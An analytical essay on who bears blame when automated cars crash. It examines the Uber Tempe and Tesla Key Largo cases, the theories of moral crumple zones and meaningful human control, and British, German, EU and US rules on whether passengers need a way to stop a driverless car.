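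Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault in this sense, since everyone knows that even careful driving exposes others to some danger. If the slightest fault is enough for luck to increase a driver's guilt, then every driver who has a fatal accident is gravely guilty, which even Nagel would reject. They find it absurd that luck should have no effect on the guilt of a faultless driver but a large effect on the guilt of a driver who is only slightly at fault.

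This is a strong argument against blaming the unlucky user. It is a weaker argument against only making them pay, because insurance would spread the cost anyway and the result might be similar to a shared fund. A shared fund could also make carmakers careless, so Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want manufacturers to keep some liability, particularly when they knowingly sell a dangerous car.

### When intervening does more good than harm

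Letting riders intervene works as a safeguard only if they prevent more harm in real failures than they cause by mistake. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin warn that this may not hold as software improves.

The numbers below are invented to show how the condition works. They cover a million trips on which the software would cause ten crashes if nobody intervened. All crashes count as equally bad.

| | Steering wheel | Button that slows the car |
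|---|---|---|
| Crashes the software would cause | 10 | 10 |
| Share that riders prevent | 40% | 20% |
| Crashes prevented | 4 | 2 |
| Mistaken interventions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of mistakes that cause a crash | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Crashes caused | 5 | 0.5 |
| Overall effect | 1 more crash | 1.5 fewer crashes |

The wheel prevents twice as many crashes as the button but still causes more harm than it prevents. The button prevents more harm than it causes, even though riders misuse it ten times as often, because a mistake with it is seldom serious. But if better software caused only two crashes in a million trips, the button would prevent 0.4 crashes and still cause 0.5, so removing it would be slightly safer.

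Takeover experiments give a rough idea of how many crashes people might prevent, but very little evidence about how often people intervene by mistake. Zhang and colleagues counted only takeovers that followed an alert or a critical event, so their figures leave out people who grabbed the wheel for no reason. One Tesla user in Suryana and colleagues' study kept a foot on the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override sudden braking. Overriding the brakes helps if the car has braked for a shadow with a lorry close behind, but it could be fatal if the car has braked for a child the driver has not seen.

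Crash counts also don't show the risk to people outside the car. If giving passengers a steering wheel made them safer but put cyclists in more danger, a small overall gain in safety would not obviously justify it.

### Passengers and stop buttons

A passenger who took the wheel would probably do worse than the drivers in these studies. Schnebelen and colleagues accepted only people who had held a licence for at least two years and drove regularly. Among them, those who drove more each year were more likely to avoid a crash. The participants had also practised with the car and knew that it might ask them to take over. A robotaxi passenger may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive, and would usually be taking over for the first time.

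Noticing a failure is a different skill, and passengers may not be so bad at it. They have no duty to watch for hours, so they would mostly act when something caught their attention, as the cones and warning lights caught Slade's. But they are likely to raise more false alarms than a trained supervisor, who knows better how the car normally behaves.

A stop request suits these abilities better than a steering wheel does. The passenger doesn't have to judge a gap in traffic, as many of the drivers in the simulator seem to have failed to do, and most of those who succeeded there had stopped or slowed sharply. But the passenger still has to make the request in time. At 70 miles an hour, with a stationary vehicle 250 metres ahead, the passenger would have nearly six seconds to press a button that braked hard. If it braked at a gentler 3 metres per second squared, to protect whoever was behind,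 the passenger would have less than three seconds, which is about the average takeover time. If the button made the software find a parking place, stopping would take longer still.

A car whose passenger may be asleep should not depend on the passenger responding. The simulated car in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* lets people sleep on a reclined seat, gives them 30 seconds' warning and comes to a standstill if nobody takes over. This works only when the software detects the problem, so it would not replace a stop button for cases in which the passenger notices first.

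On Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's reasoning, giving passengers a button would give them at most a narrow duty to use it. A passenger who read a book while the car approached a hazard would not be negligent, because nobody had asked them to watch. But a passenger who sees the car heading for a cyclist, knows what the button does and has several seconds to press it deserves some blame for not doing so, like someone in a taxi who spots a cyclist the driver has missed and says nothing. It may be hard to prove afterwards what the passenger saw and how long they had.

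## Two fatal crashes with a person meant to supervise

In two American crashes, the person behind the wheel was supposed to supervise the car and could have braked, but was looking down. An Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, and a Tesla killed Naibel Benavides Leon in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A robotaxi passenger has less control and no duty to watch, but these are the cases in which prosecutors and jurors have had to divide blame among a person, a car and a company.

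### Tempe, second by second

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Uber's experimental software was driving a Volvo XC90 along North Mill Avenue. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to supervise it, was alone in the car. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal blame, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

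| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; expects her to stay still or travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, with the same two predictions | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Still looking down |
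| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path; can no longer steer round her; holds off braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gentle slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as Vasquez takes the wheel | Steers left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. It therefore treated Herzberg as a new object each time it relabeled her. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its supervisors to watch for them.

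Uber had also restricted the software's braking. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up very suddenly, the software waited one second before acting. This gave it time to rule out a false alarm and gave the supervisor time to take over, but it did not alert the supervisor when the wait began. After the wait, it braked hard only if that would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

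Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road with that braking on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, also found on a closed course that the standard car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

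### What Vasquez could have done

Vasquez looked towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records did not support this. According to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), her lawyers later said she had been reading work messages on a company phone on her knee while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat.

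Whichever screen she was looking at, she was not watching the road. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, with Herzberg in plain view under the street lights. The NTSB calculated that a watchful supervisor would have had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds to stop short of her. That is less than the average takeover time in simulators, 2.72 seconds, but people whose job is to watch the road seem to be much quicker. Slowing the car might also have been enough. In Volvo's simulation, the brakes came on only 1.4 seconds before impact, and in most versions this slowed the car enough for Herzberg to walk clear.

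So Vasquez could probably have saved Herzberg, but Uber had made it less likely that she would. In the autumn of 2017 it had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded every supervisor, but managers seldom looked at the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a problem. Even so, in under a year they had caught 18 supervisors breaking the phone rules. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety procedures, Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there as contributing factors.

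### One conviction

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County because Maricopa had worked with Uber before. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons, but she asked for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen", which is the right question to ask before blaming a supervisor for a death. One could ask a similar question of Uber about the braking rules, which the letter does not mention.

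Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, but the case against Vasquez took much longer. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday reported that the prosecutor told the hearing Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road, and that her lawyer said such a crash was only a matter of time because Uber had put her in the car without a second employee.

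These arguments are compatible. Vasquez can have neglected her job while Uber gave her a job that people predictably neglect.

### Key Largo: a jury divides the fault

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's Level 2 system. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV on the hard shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. She died and he was injured.

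In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, Marquette University Law School reported. Tesla was to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the victims, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

The victims' lawyers argued that the car lacked a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that they were watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), a brief from business groups supporting Tesla, responds that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, because McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the safety features. It also argues that braking for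 objects beside the road would have caused needless stops and risked collisions from behind, and that nobody needs a warning that distracted driving can kill.

Tesla's strongest defence is that McGee was pressing the accelerator. A driver who overrides the software has taken back part of the driving, so it is harder to blame the software for the crash. But this does not answer the complaint that Tesla let drivers stop watching the road. The danger was well known by 2019. After a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB had asked six makers of Level 2 systems to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention and alerting those who were not. It is less certain that a driver-monitoring camera would have made McGee look up in time.

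Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). The victims' side replied that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still asking the court to reverse the verdict and blaming McGee's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

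### Does blame collect on the nearest person?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone". In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that when a complex automated system fails, people tend to hold the nearest human operator responsible, even if that person had limited control over what the system did. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The term refers to the crumple zone that protects the people inside a car, though Elish says the moral kind protects the technology and its reputation instead.

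Elish predicts that blame will fall on the nearest person and argues that this blame is misplaced. The prediction fits the criminal case in Tempe very well, since Vasquez was the nearest person and the only one convicted. The argument that the blame is misplaced fits less well. She had a brake pedal, a clear view and enough time, and her lapse was not just the gradual loss of attention common in people who watch a reliable machine. On her previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. The NTSB describes this as deliberate, though it also calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a system that seldom fails. It is reasonable to blame her for starting the show and to blame Uber for relying on one unmonitored person to resist the temptation.

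The Key Largo crash is harder to explain with Elish's account. McGee arguably had more control than Vasquez, since his foot was on the accelerator, yet the jury assigned Tesla a third of the fault and imposed heavy punitive damages on it. Tesla had asked the judge to rule that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries, which is close to what Elish would predict, but the judge refused.

The difference may have more to do with the type of court than with the facts. A civil jury in Florida could divide fault into percentages, but criminal courts don't apportion guilt, so convicting Vasquez did not lessen any guilt Uber might have had. Arizona could have prosecuted both or neither. Showing that Vasquez served as a crumple zone would require evidence that prosecutors were less willing to pursue Uber because they could charge her, and Polk's unexplained letter doesn't provide it.

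Who was hurt may also matter. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the plaintiff in the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash was a driver who had been drinking, and that the jury cleared Tesla. Benavides Leon was a bystander who had never agreed to rely on Autopilot. Jurors who think a driver accepted the risk may still want to hold the company responsible for harm to a bystander.

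People who had no control over the car can also be blamed. Herzberg broke Arizona law by crossing where she did, and tests found methamphetamine in her blood at a level that strongly indicates impairment. But the central reservation had a brick path leading towards where she crossed, alongside signs telling pedestrians not to use it. The city replaced the path with rocks after she died. Uber's experiment put her at risk as a third party without her being asked, and her mistake does not excuse the car's failure to avoid her, since it had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash.

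### Experiments on blame

Two court cases cannot show how people generally assign blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested this by asking people to judge imaginary crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a person or a machine. In some crashes, only the second driver was at fault, because the main driver was doing the right thing until the second wrongly intervened. In others, both were at fault, because the main driver made a mistake and the second failed to correct it.

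When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When a person and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less. This happened whichever was the main driver, so participants were not simply blaming whoever had the last chance to act. Awad and colleagues concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that leaving safety standards to juries could therefore be a mistake.

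The Tempe crash has the same structure as the stories in which both drivers err. In the Key Largo case, the jury also assigned the larger share of fault, 67%, to the human. But the evidence may have justified that share, so the verdict is only weak evidence of a bias. The verdict also doesn't fit the worry that juries will react too weakly, because it included $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors heard detailed arguments about what Tesla could have built, whereas participants in an experiment read a short story that gives them little reason to think about the manufacturer.

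*Humans, machines, and double standards* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023), a later study, seems to point the other way. In its crash scenarios, a car had to either hit pedestrians or drive into an obstacle and kill the person inside. In the first experiment, 187 participants judged human drivers and 173 judged self-driving cars, on a scale from "very reprehensible" to "very justifiable". Participants rated the human drivers' actions as more justifiable, whichever choice the driver made and however many people died. In a second experiment, giving the car a first name, Alina, and describing it as if it had thoughts reduced the difference but did not eliminate it.

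The two results can both be true. Nobody in Mayer and colleagues' stories had made a mistake, since braking in time was impossible, and each participant judged only one kind of driver. People may dislike a machine making a deadly choice and still blame the human once they learn that the human was careless. The studies also measured different things, since judging an action hard to justify differs from assigning someone a larger share of the blame. Mayer and colleagues' participants were mostly women, with an average age of 27, so their judgments may not match those of a typical jury.

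If this reading is right, people blame the car less when a supervisor was careless, but a passenger who had no task to neglect doesn't change how much they blame it. Neither study tested this directly.

### Tracking and tracing

Elish's thesis is about blame going to the wrong person. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions that must hold for blame to go to the right person. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues restate these conditions for engineers in *Meaningful human control* (2021).

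The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the moral reasons relevant to the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, which tracks temperature because its mercury rises and falls with temperature and not with humidity. One can find out what a car tracks by changing a single feature of the situation and seeing whether the car behaves differently.

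The second, tracing, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to properly understand what it can do, including its possible effects, and their own moral responsibility for it.

The car in Tempe failed the tracking test because its response depended on how the software labelled Herzberg. According to the NTSB, if the software had labelled her a pedestrian throughout the same walk, it might have predicted from her movement that she would cross. The reason to brake, that a person was about to be hit, would have been the same in both cases.

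Uber could say that its braking rules tracked a different moral reason, the danger of stopping hard for nothing. This is fair, since 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its cars in self-driving mode were cases of another vehicle running into the back. Fear of false alarms may justify waiting a second, but it does not explain why, after that second, the software would brake hard if it could still prevent a collision but not if braking would only make the collision less severe. A false alarm is no more likely in the second case. It is hard to think of a reason Herzberg could have accepted for hitting her at 39 mph when a slower impact was possible.

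The car did respond to Vasquez, since its automated system disengaged as soon as she took the wheel. But a system that responds to its supervisor tracks the right reasons only while the supervisor is paying attention to them.

Tracing is less clear-cut. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode. She knew that pedestrians crossed there and that her job was to stop the car from hitting them, so the crash seems to trace to her. The objection is that understanding her job did not give her the power to stay alert. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio, 2023) argues that people deserve less blame if they had no fair opportunity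 to meet their obligations. Less blame is about right for Vasquez, who had some opportunity to meet hers but wasted much of it.

The engineers who wrote the braking rules are the other candidates. They knew that the car would depend on its supervisor in the worst emergencies. Managers had recordings they could have used to check how often supervisors looked away. But Uber had no safety division, and the head of operations, who doubled as safety manager, had no background in safety management. Perhaps nobody connected the car's dependence on supervisors with how often they looked away. A strict reader would say that tracing therefore failed. A more lenient one would say that it succeeded because somebody at Uber understood the braking rules well enough, though that person's responsibility had no legal consequences for anyone. The theory doesn't specify how much one person has to understand,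 which matters a great deal in a company of over 1,000 people.

### Why the person in control can be somewhere else

Neither condition requires a driver. A car can satisfy the tracking condition by responding to the right reasons, even if no one gives it a command, and tracing can lead back to a designer. Mecacci and colleagues therefore want to keep people in control while giving drivers as small an active role as possible, partly because people are bad at monitoring machines.

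After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep track of an object's earlier positions, to allow for people crossing away from crosswalks, and to brake hard even when braking could only make a collision less severe. In Uber's own simulation, the new version recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The people who made those changes did more to make the car protect someone in Herzberg's position than Vasquez did from behind the wheel.

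One may object that this stretches the word "control". An engineer who is asleep when the car brakes isn't controlling it as a driver does, and can't change their mind if something unexpected happens. "Responsible design" might be a better name for what the theory describes. The theory's defenders can reply that drivers control a car partly through habits they formed years ago, and that we hold them responsible for those habits. I find this reply only half convincing as an account of control, but even if the objection is right, the theory can still largely serve its main purpose, which is to find someone who can fairly answer for a crash.

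It matters more to the passenger. A robotaxi could satisfy both conditions and still ignore everything its passenger wanted, if its designers had decided that the passenger's reasons were irrelevant. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that tracking leaves open whose reasons count. A passenger who can see the car heading into roadworks has a reason that plainly should count. Passengers' comfort is also not a reliable sign that the car is responding to the right things. In Suryana and colleagues' interviews, Tesla drivers described 26 occasions when they felt safe with the car's braking, but on seven of those the car was not braking as they wanted.

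### The passenger in the back seat

Uber carried passengers in its test cars until November 2017, four months before Herzberg died. Suppose a passenger had been sitting behind Vasquez that night, watching the same show and looking up at the same moments. The passenger would have done nothing wrong, because only Vasquez had agreed to watch the road. The passenger also had no controls and could not have prevented the crash, so the state could not truthfully accuse them of anything. Passengers in this position have little to fear from these two cases, because both people who were blamed had neglected their own task.

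A stop button would let a passenger stop the car without giving them Vasquez's job of supervising it. Even with a button that braked hard, a passenger could have saved Herzberg only by noticing her from the back seat and pressing it within about two seconds of the car leaving the bend. A passenger who saw her and froze would usually be blameless. One who had time to press the button and chose not to should still bear only a small share of the blame, because they were the last and least prepared of the people who could have helped. That share should not reduce what the company owes for a car that needed the passenger's help.

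The greater danger is that a company will rely on the button. Uber let its software hold off braking in an emergency because a person was there to brake. A robotaxi company could rely on its passengers in the same way, and if Awad and colleagues are right, the public would blame the software less after hearing that a passenger had failed to press the button. A company should therefore have to show that its cars are safe enough even if nobody presses the button.

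Judging the passenger fairly would also take evidence. Investigators knew where Vasquez was looking because a camera was filming her, and they had her streaming records. Holding passengers to account for not pressing a button would mean recording their faces on every ride. That much surveillance is hard to justify for the occasional chance to blame someone who had only paid to be driven home.

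## What the law asks of the people inside the car

Arizona prosecuted Vasquez under general criminal law, so prosecutors had to work out after Herzberg's death what a person in her seat should have seen and done. Britain and Germany have tried to settle this in advance by giving the people in and around automated cars legal roles with different duties. American regulators have focused on equipment and are now deciding whether cars need any controls that the people inside can use.

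### From Oxford to a London theatre

Suppose Nadia drives to the M40, lets her car drive itself along the motorway, takes the wheel again at the last junction, parks on the edge of London and rides to a theatre in a driverless taxi. Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, she would be a driver, then a "user-in-charge", then a driver again and finally a passenger.

Ordinary traffic law applies until she switches on the motorway software and becomes the user-in-charge. The Act sets three conditions for this role. The government must have authorised the car and the feature, the feature must be on, and the person must be in the car and in a position to control it, but not controlling it. The feature must also be able to drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road, ready to step in. Tesla's Autopilot and Uber's test software both needed someone to watch the road, so neither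 McGee nor Vasquez would have been a user-in-charge.

Section 47 of the Act protects a user-in-charge from prosecution for any offence arising from the way the car drives. If Nadia's car does 70 mph in a 50 mph zone, she gets no speeding ticket. The company that put the car forward for authorisation is responsible for how it drives, as the law firm SHMA explains in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.

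The immunity covers the car's signals and lights, but the same section excludes the driver's condition and qualifications. Nadia has to be licensed and sober because she may soon have to drive. According to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, she can still commit an offence by using a car in a dangerous state, so an owner who ignores failing brakes can't use the software as an excuse.

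As the last junction approaches, the car issues a transition demand, an alert telling the user-in-charge to take control within a set time. If Nadia takes control, she is the driver again. If she ignores the alert, her immunity ends when the time runs out. The car should still respond safely, probably by stopping, but she could face prosecution if it stops in a live lane and somebody runs into it.

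Nadia may also take over promptly and find that the software has already put the car too close to a lorry. She keeps her immunity for the resulting crash unless her own conduct after taking over also contributed to it and fell below what one could reasonably expect of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". That qualification matters because many of the licensed drivers in Schnebelen and colleagues' simulator crashed despite a clear warning, so a court that judged Nadia as if she had been driving all along would be asking too much.

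Under the Act, Nadia keeps her immunity even if she does not watch the road. If the car drove towards a row of cones without issuing a demand, and she looked up from her book, saw them and did nothing, she would commit no driving offence. The Law Commissions, the official bodies whose 2022 report led to the Act, thought it unfair to expect people to respond to anything except a clear and timely demand. The takeover experiments support something close to this rule, but it is lenient towards someone who sees the danger and has plenty of time to act.

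In the driverless taxi, Nadia has no driving duties and may be asleep or drunk, but a licensed operator has to oversee the trip. The same rules would not apply if she climbed into the back of her own car on the motorway, because she would no longer be in a position to take control. The Act makes it an offence to use a car on the road with no driver, user-in-charge or licensed operator. To make these boundaries clear, the authorisation must specify whether each feature needs a user-in-charge and how people switch it on and off, as 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains.

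Most of this is not yet in force. The government has postponed the full scheme from 2026 to late 2027, and the user-in-charge sections are still marked as prospective in the official text. If Nadia read a book on the M40 today, she would legally be a driver who was not watching the road.

More of the law covering the taxi part of the trip is already in force. Most of the rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* reports that since 1 January the old offence of tampering with a vehicle has expressly covered self-driving equipment and its software. New regulations will restrict how companies market automated vehicles from 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons'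 *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*. These restrictions may prevent some of the false confidence that Suryana and colleagues found among Tesla users.

### Germany's two answers

In 2017, an Ethics Commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. It asked that people always be able to tell whether a car is driverless or has a driver who can overrule the software and remains accountable. It also wanted designers to make sudden emergency handovers to the driver virtually unnecessary, and cars to reach a safe state without human help. The commission valued the option to override but did not want safety to depend on someone using it at the last moment.

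The German parliament amended the Road Traffic Act in the same year. The amended act lets drivers using highly automated software turn their attention away from the road, but they must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the software prompts them. They must also take over without delay when they realise, or obvious circumstances should make them realise, that conditions are no longer suitable for the software. In Germany, Nadia would have to respond to the cones even if the car had not detected them.

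The German rule makes use of what people happen to see, and it is hard to sympathise with someone who sees a crash coming and keeps reading. But "should have realised" is a risky test for someone the law has just allowed to look away. Warning signs nearly always seem obvious after a crash, and a cautious person would have to keep glancing up, which is the tiring work that automation was supposed to remove. The duty seems fair if it covers only what the person actually noticed or could not have missed, such as a burst tyre.

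In 2021 Germany added rules for cars that need no driver. These require a "technical supervisor", a person who is normally outside the car and does not have to watch it continuously. The supervisor must be able to switch off the driving software at any time. When the car can't continue without breaking a traffic rule, it stops safely and proposes a way to continue for the supervisor to approve. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out.

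If the car enters a safe stopped state, the technical supervisor must contact the people inside immediately. This rule would not have helped Slade, whose car did not detect that anything was wrong. It might not have covered Fulop either, because a car waiting for a pedestrian to move has not necessarily entered that state.

Britain licenses an operator, which will usually be a company, whereas Germany requires a specific person, the technical supervisor, with defined powers. The German rule makes it easier to trace a decision to somebody who can answer for it. But the supervisor could also become a crumple zone in Elish's sense, since a person looking after several cars may have to judge an unfamiliar situation through cameras in a few seconds.

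### Cars with no wheel or pedals

American vehicle standards were written for cars with a person at the wheel. NHTSA (2016) acknowledged in a letter to Google that some cars would have no occupant able to drive them. The braking standard, FMVSS 135, still requires a foot-operated brake. A company that wants to leave it out can ask NHTSA for an exemption, argue that the requirement does not apply to its car, or wait for a new rule.

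Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, eventually chose the exemption. It had first certified the vehicle itself, which has two rows of seats facing each other and no driver's position. In a letter to NHTSA, Zoox maintained that its reading of the standards was reasonable, but recognised that the agency considered hand and foot controls compulsory.

In July 2026 NHTSA allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 of these vehicles a year into commercial service for two years, on the basis that the exempt vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met every standard. NHTSA will authorise Zoox's operations in stages. Zoox may not sell the vehicles to the public and must report crashes and inappropriate stops, according to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*. Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las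 Vegas* reports that Zoox could start charging fares there on 10 August at the earliest.

Tesla certified its two-seat Cybercab itself, without an exemption, and began commercial rides in Austin, Texas, on 3 September. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into an estimated 1,000 cars. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on treating some standards as inapplicable. NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions, but Rivers (2026), in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*, found no information in the public version of Tesla's answer.

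One of those questions was whether Tesla could have temporarily fitted driver controls, certified the car, and then removed them, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. As of early November, NHTSA had not found that the Cybercab broke any standard. Outlook Business' *No Steering Wheel, No Mirrors* reported that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety told Reuters that no reasonable interpretation would let it comply.

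Tesla had reported eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November, according to Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*. Four involved driverless cars moving at under 5 mph and injured nobody. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a human supervisor, including one at 53 mph. The two groups drove in such different conditions that we can learn little from comparing them about whether the Cybercab needs a steering wheel or pedals.

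A proposed rule could make both routes unnecessary. On 26 June NHTSA proposed to stop requiring a brake pedal and a manual parking brake in cars that no human is meant to drive. These cars would have to stop within the same distances as other cars, and the braking command would have to come from equipment on board. NHTSA extended the comment period to late August. According to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the existing standard applies until a final rule takes effect. No final rule had appeared by mid-November.

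The proposal would require the brake warning light, which now has to be visible to the driver, to be visible from every seat, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). This is a little odd, because the rule would ensure that passengers learn of a brake fault but wouldn't guarantee them any way to act on it.

### Must the car stop when a passenger asks?

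The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles comes closest to a legal right to stop the car. It requires that occupants be able to request a safe stop and leave once the car is stationary. If the car's safety depends on a remote operator, occupants must also be able to call that operator. These requirements cover few people so far, partly because EU rules allow only 1,500 driverless cars of each model a year, as Soha notes.

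Under United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, the person in the driver's seat can override the software with the wheel or pedals. After a transition demand, which is a signal to take back control, the car normally waits at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The regulation gives a person in the back seat no equivalent power.

Britain's Act leaves such equipment to regulations, licences and permits. In the United States, California has long required driverless cars to have a two-way voice link between passengers and remote staff, but federal standards require neither a link nor a stop control. When NHTSA allowed Zoox's earlier demonstration rides, it recorded that passengers could speak to the company's remote centre at any time, but this link was part of Zoox's own design.

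NHTSA expects manufacturers to give passengers a way to tell the car to stop, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA's Plan For Autonomous Car Brakes*. But it does not propose to require one, and it takes "no position" on how the car should respond. It would instead rely on its power to order recalls of defective cars. AAMVA (2026), which represents the officials who license drivers and enforce traffic law in the United States and Canada, objects that different stop controls in different cars could confuse people in an emergency. It wants NHTSA to decide how these controls should work before dropping the brake pedal requirement.

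The industry paper *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, 2019) recommends that every robotaxi have an emergency stop feature that is always available and reasonably easy to reach. When a passenger uses it, the car should look for an immediately available place to stop outside the traffic. If there is none, it should make a controlled stop in its lane and stay there until somebody, such as the fleet operator, authorises it to move. The passenger should get immediate feedback, for example by feeling the car slow down.

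On Highway 101, this would probably have helped Slade more than a request to pull over, because the car would not have kept driving while looking for a good spot. He might still have been stopped in a work zone. The consortium recognises this kind of danger and suggests research into whether passengers should be able to cancel a stop they have started.

### Why remove the pedals?

NHTSA's main safety argument is that passengers could misuse manual controls, by accident or on purpose. A child might step on a brake pedal, or a drunk passenger might stamp on it at 70 mph as a joke. Every control also gives an attacker inside the car another way to endanger people in other vehicles, who did not choose to share the risk.

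Even licensed drivers make mistakes with pedals. On 4 December NHTSA rejected a petition to recall an estimated 2.2 million Teslas for sudden acceleration and concluded that drivers had probably pressed the wrong pedal, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets a big win regarding 2.2 million vehicle sudden acceleration recall*. This is good evidence against giving passengers a full set of controls. It is weaker evidence against giving them only a brake, since there would be no accelerator to confuse it with, and weaker still against a button that only sends the software a request to stop.

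Requiring driver equipment in cars that will never have a human driver also has a downside. NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison argues in *Trump’s Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* that removing such requirements will help prevent deaths and let more people travel. If the software drives better than people do, a rule that delays it may lead to more deaths, though requiring a brake pedal is unlikely to cause much delay, since many robotaxis already have one.

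### Why keep a way to stop?

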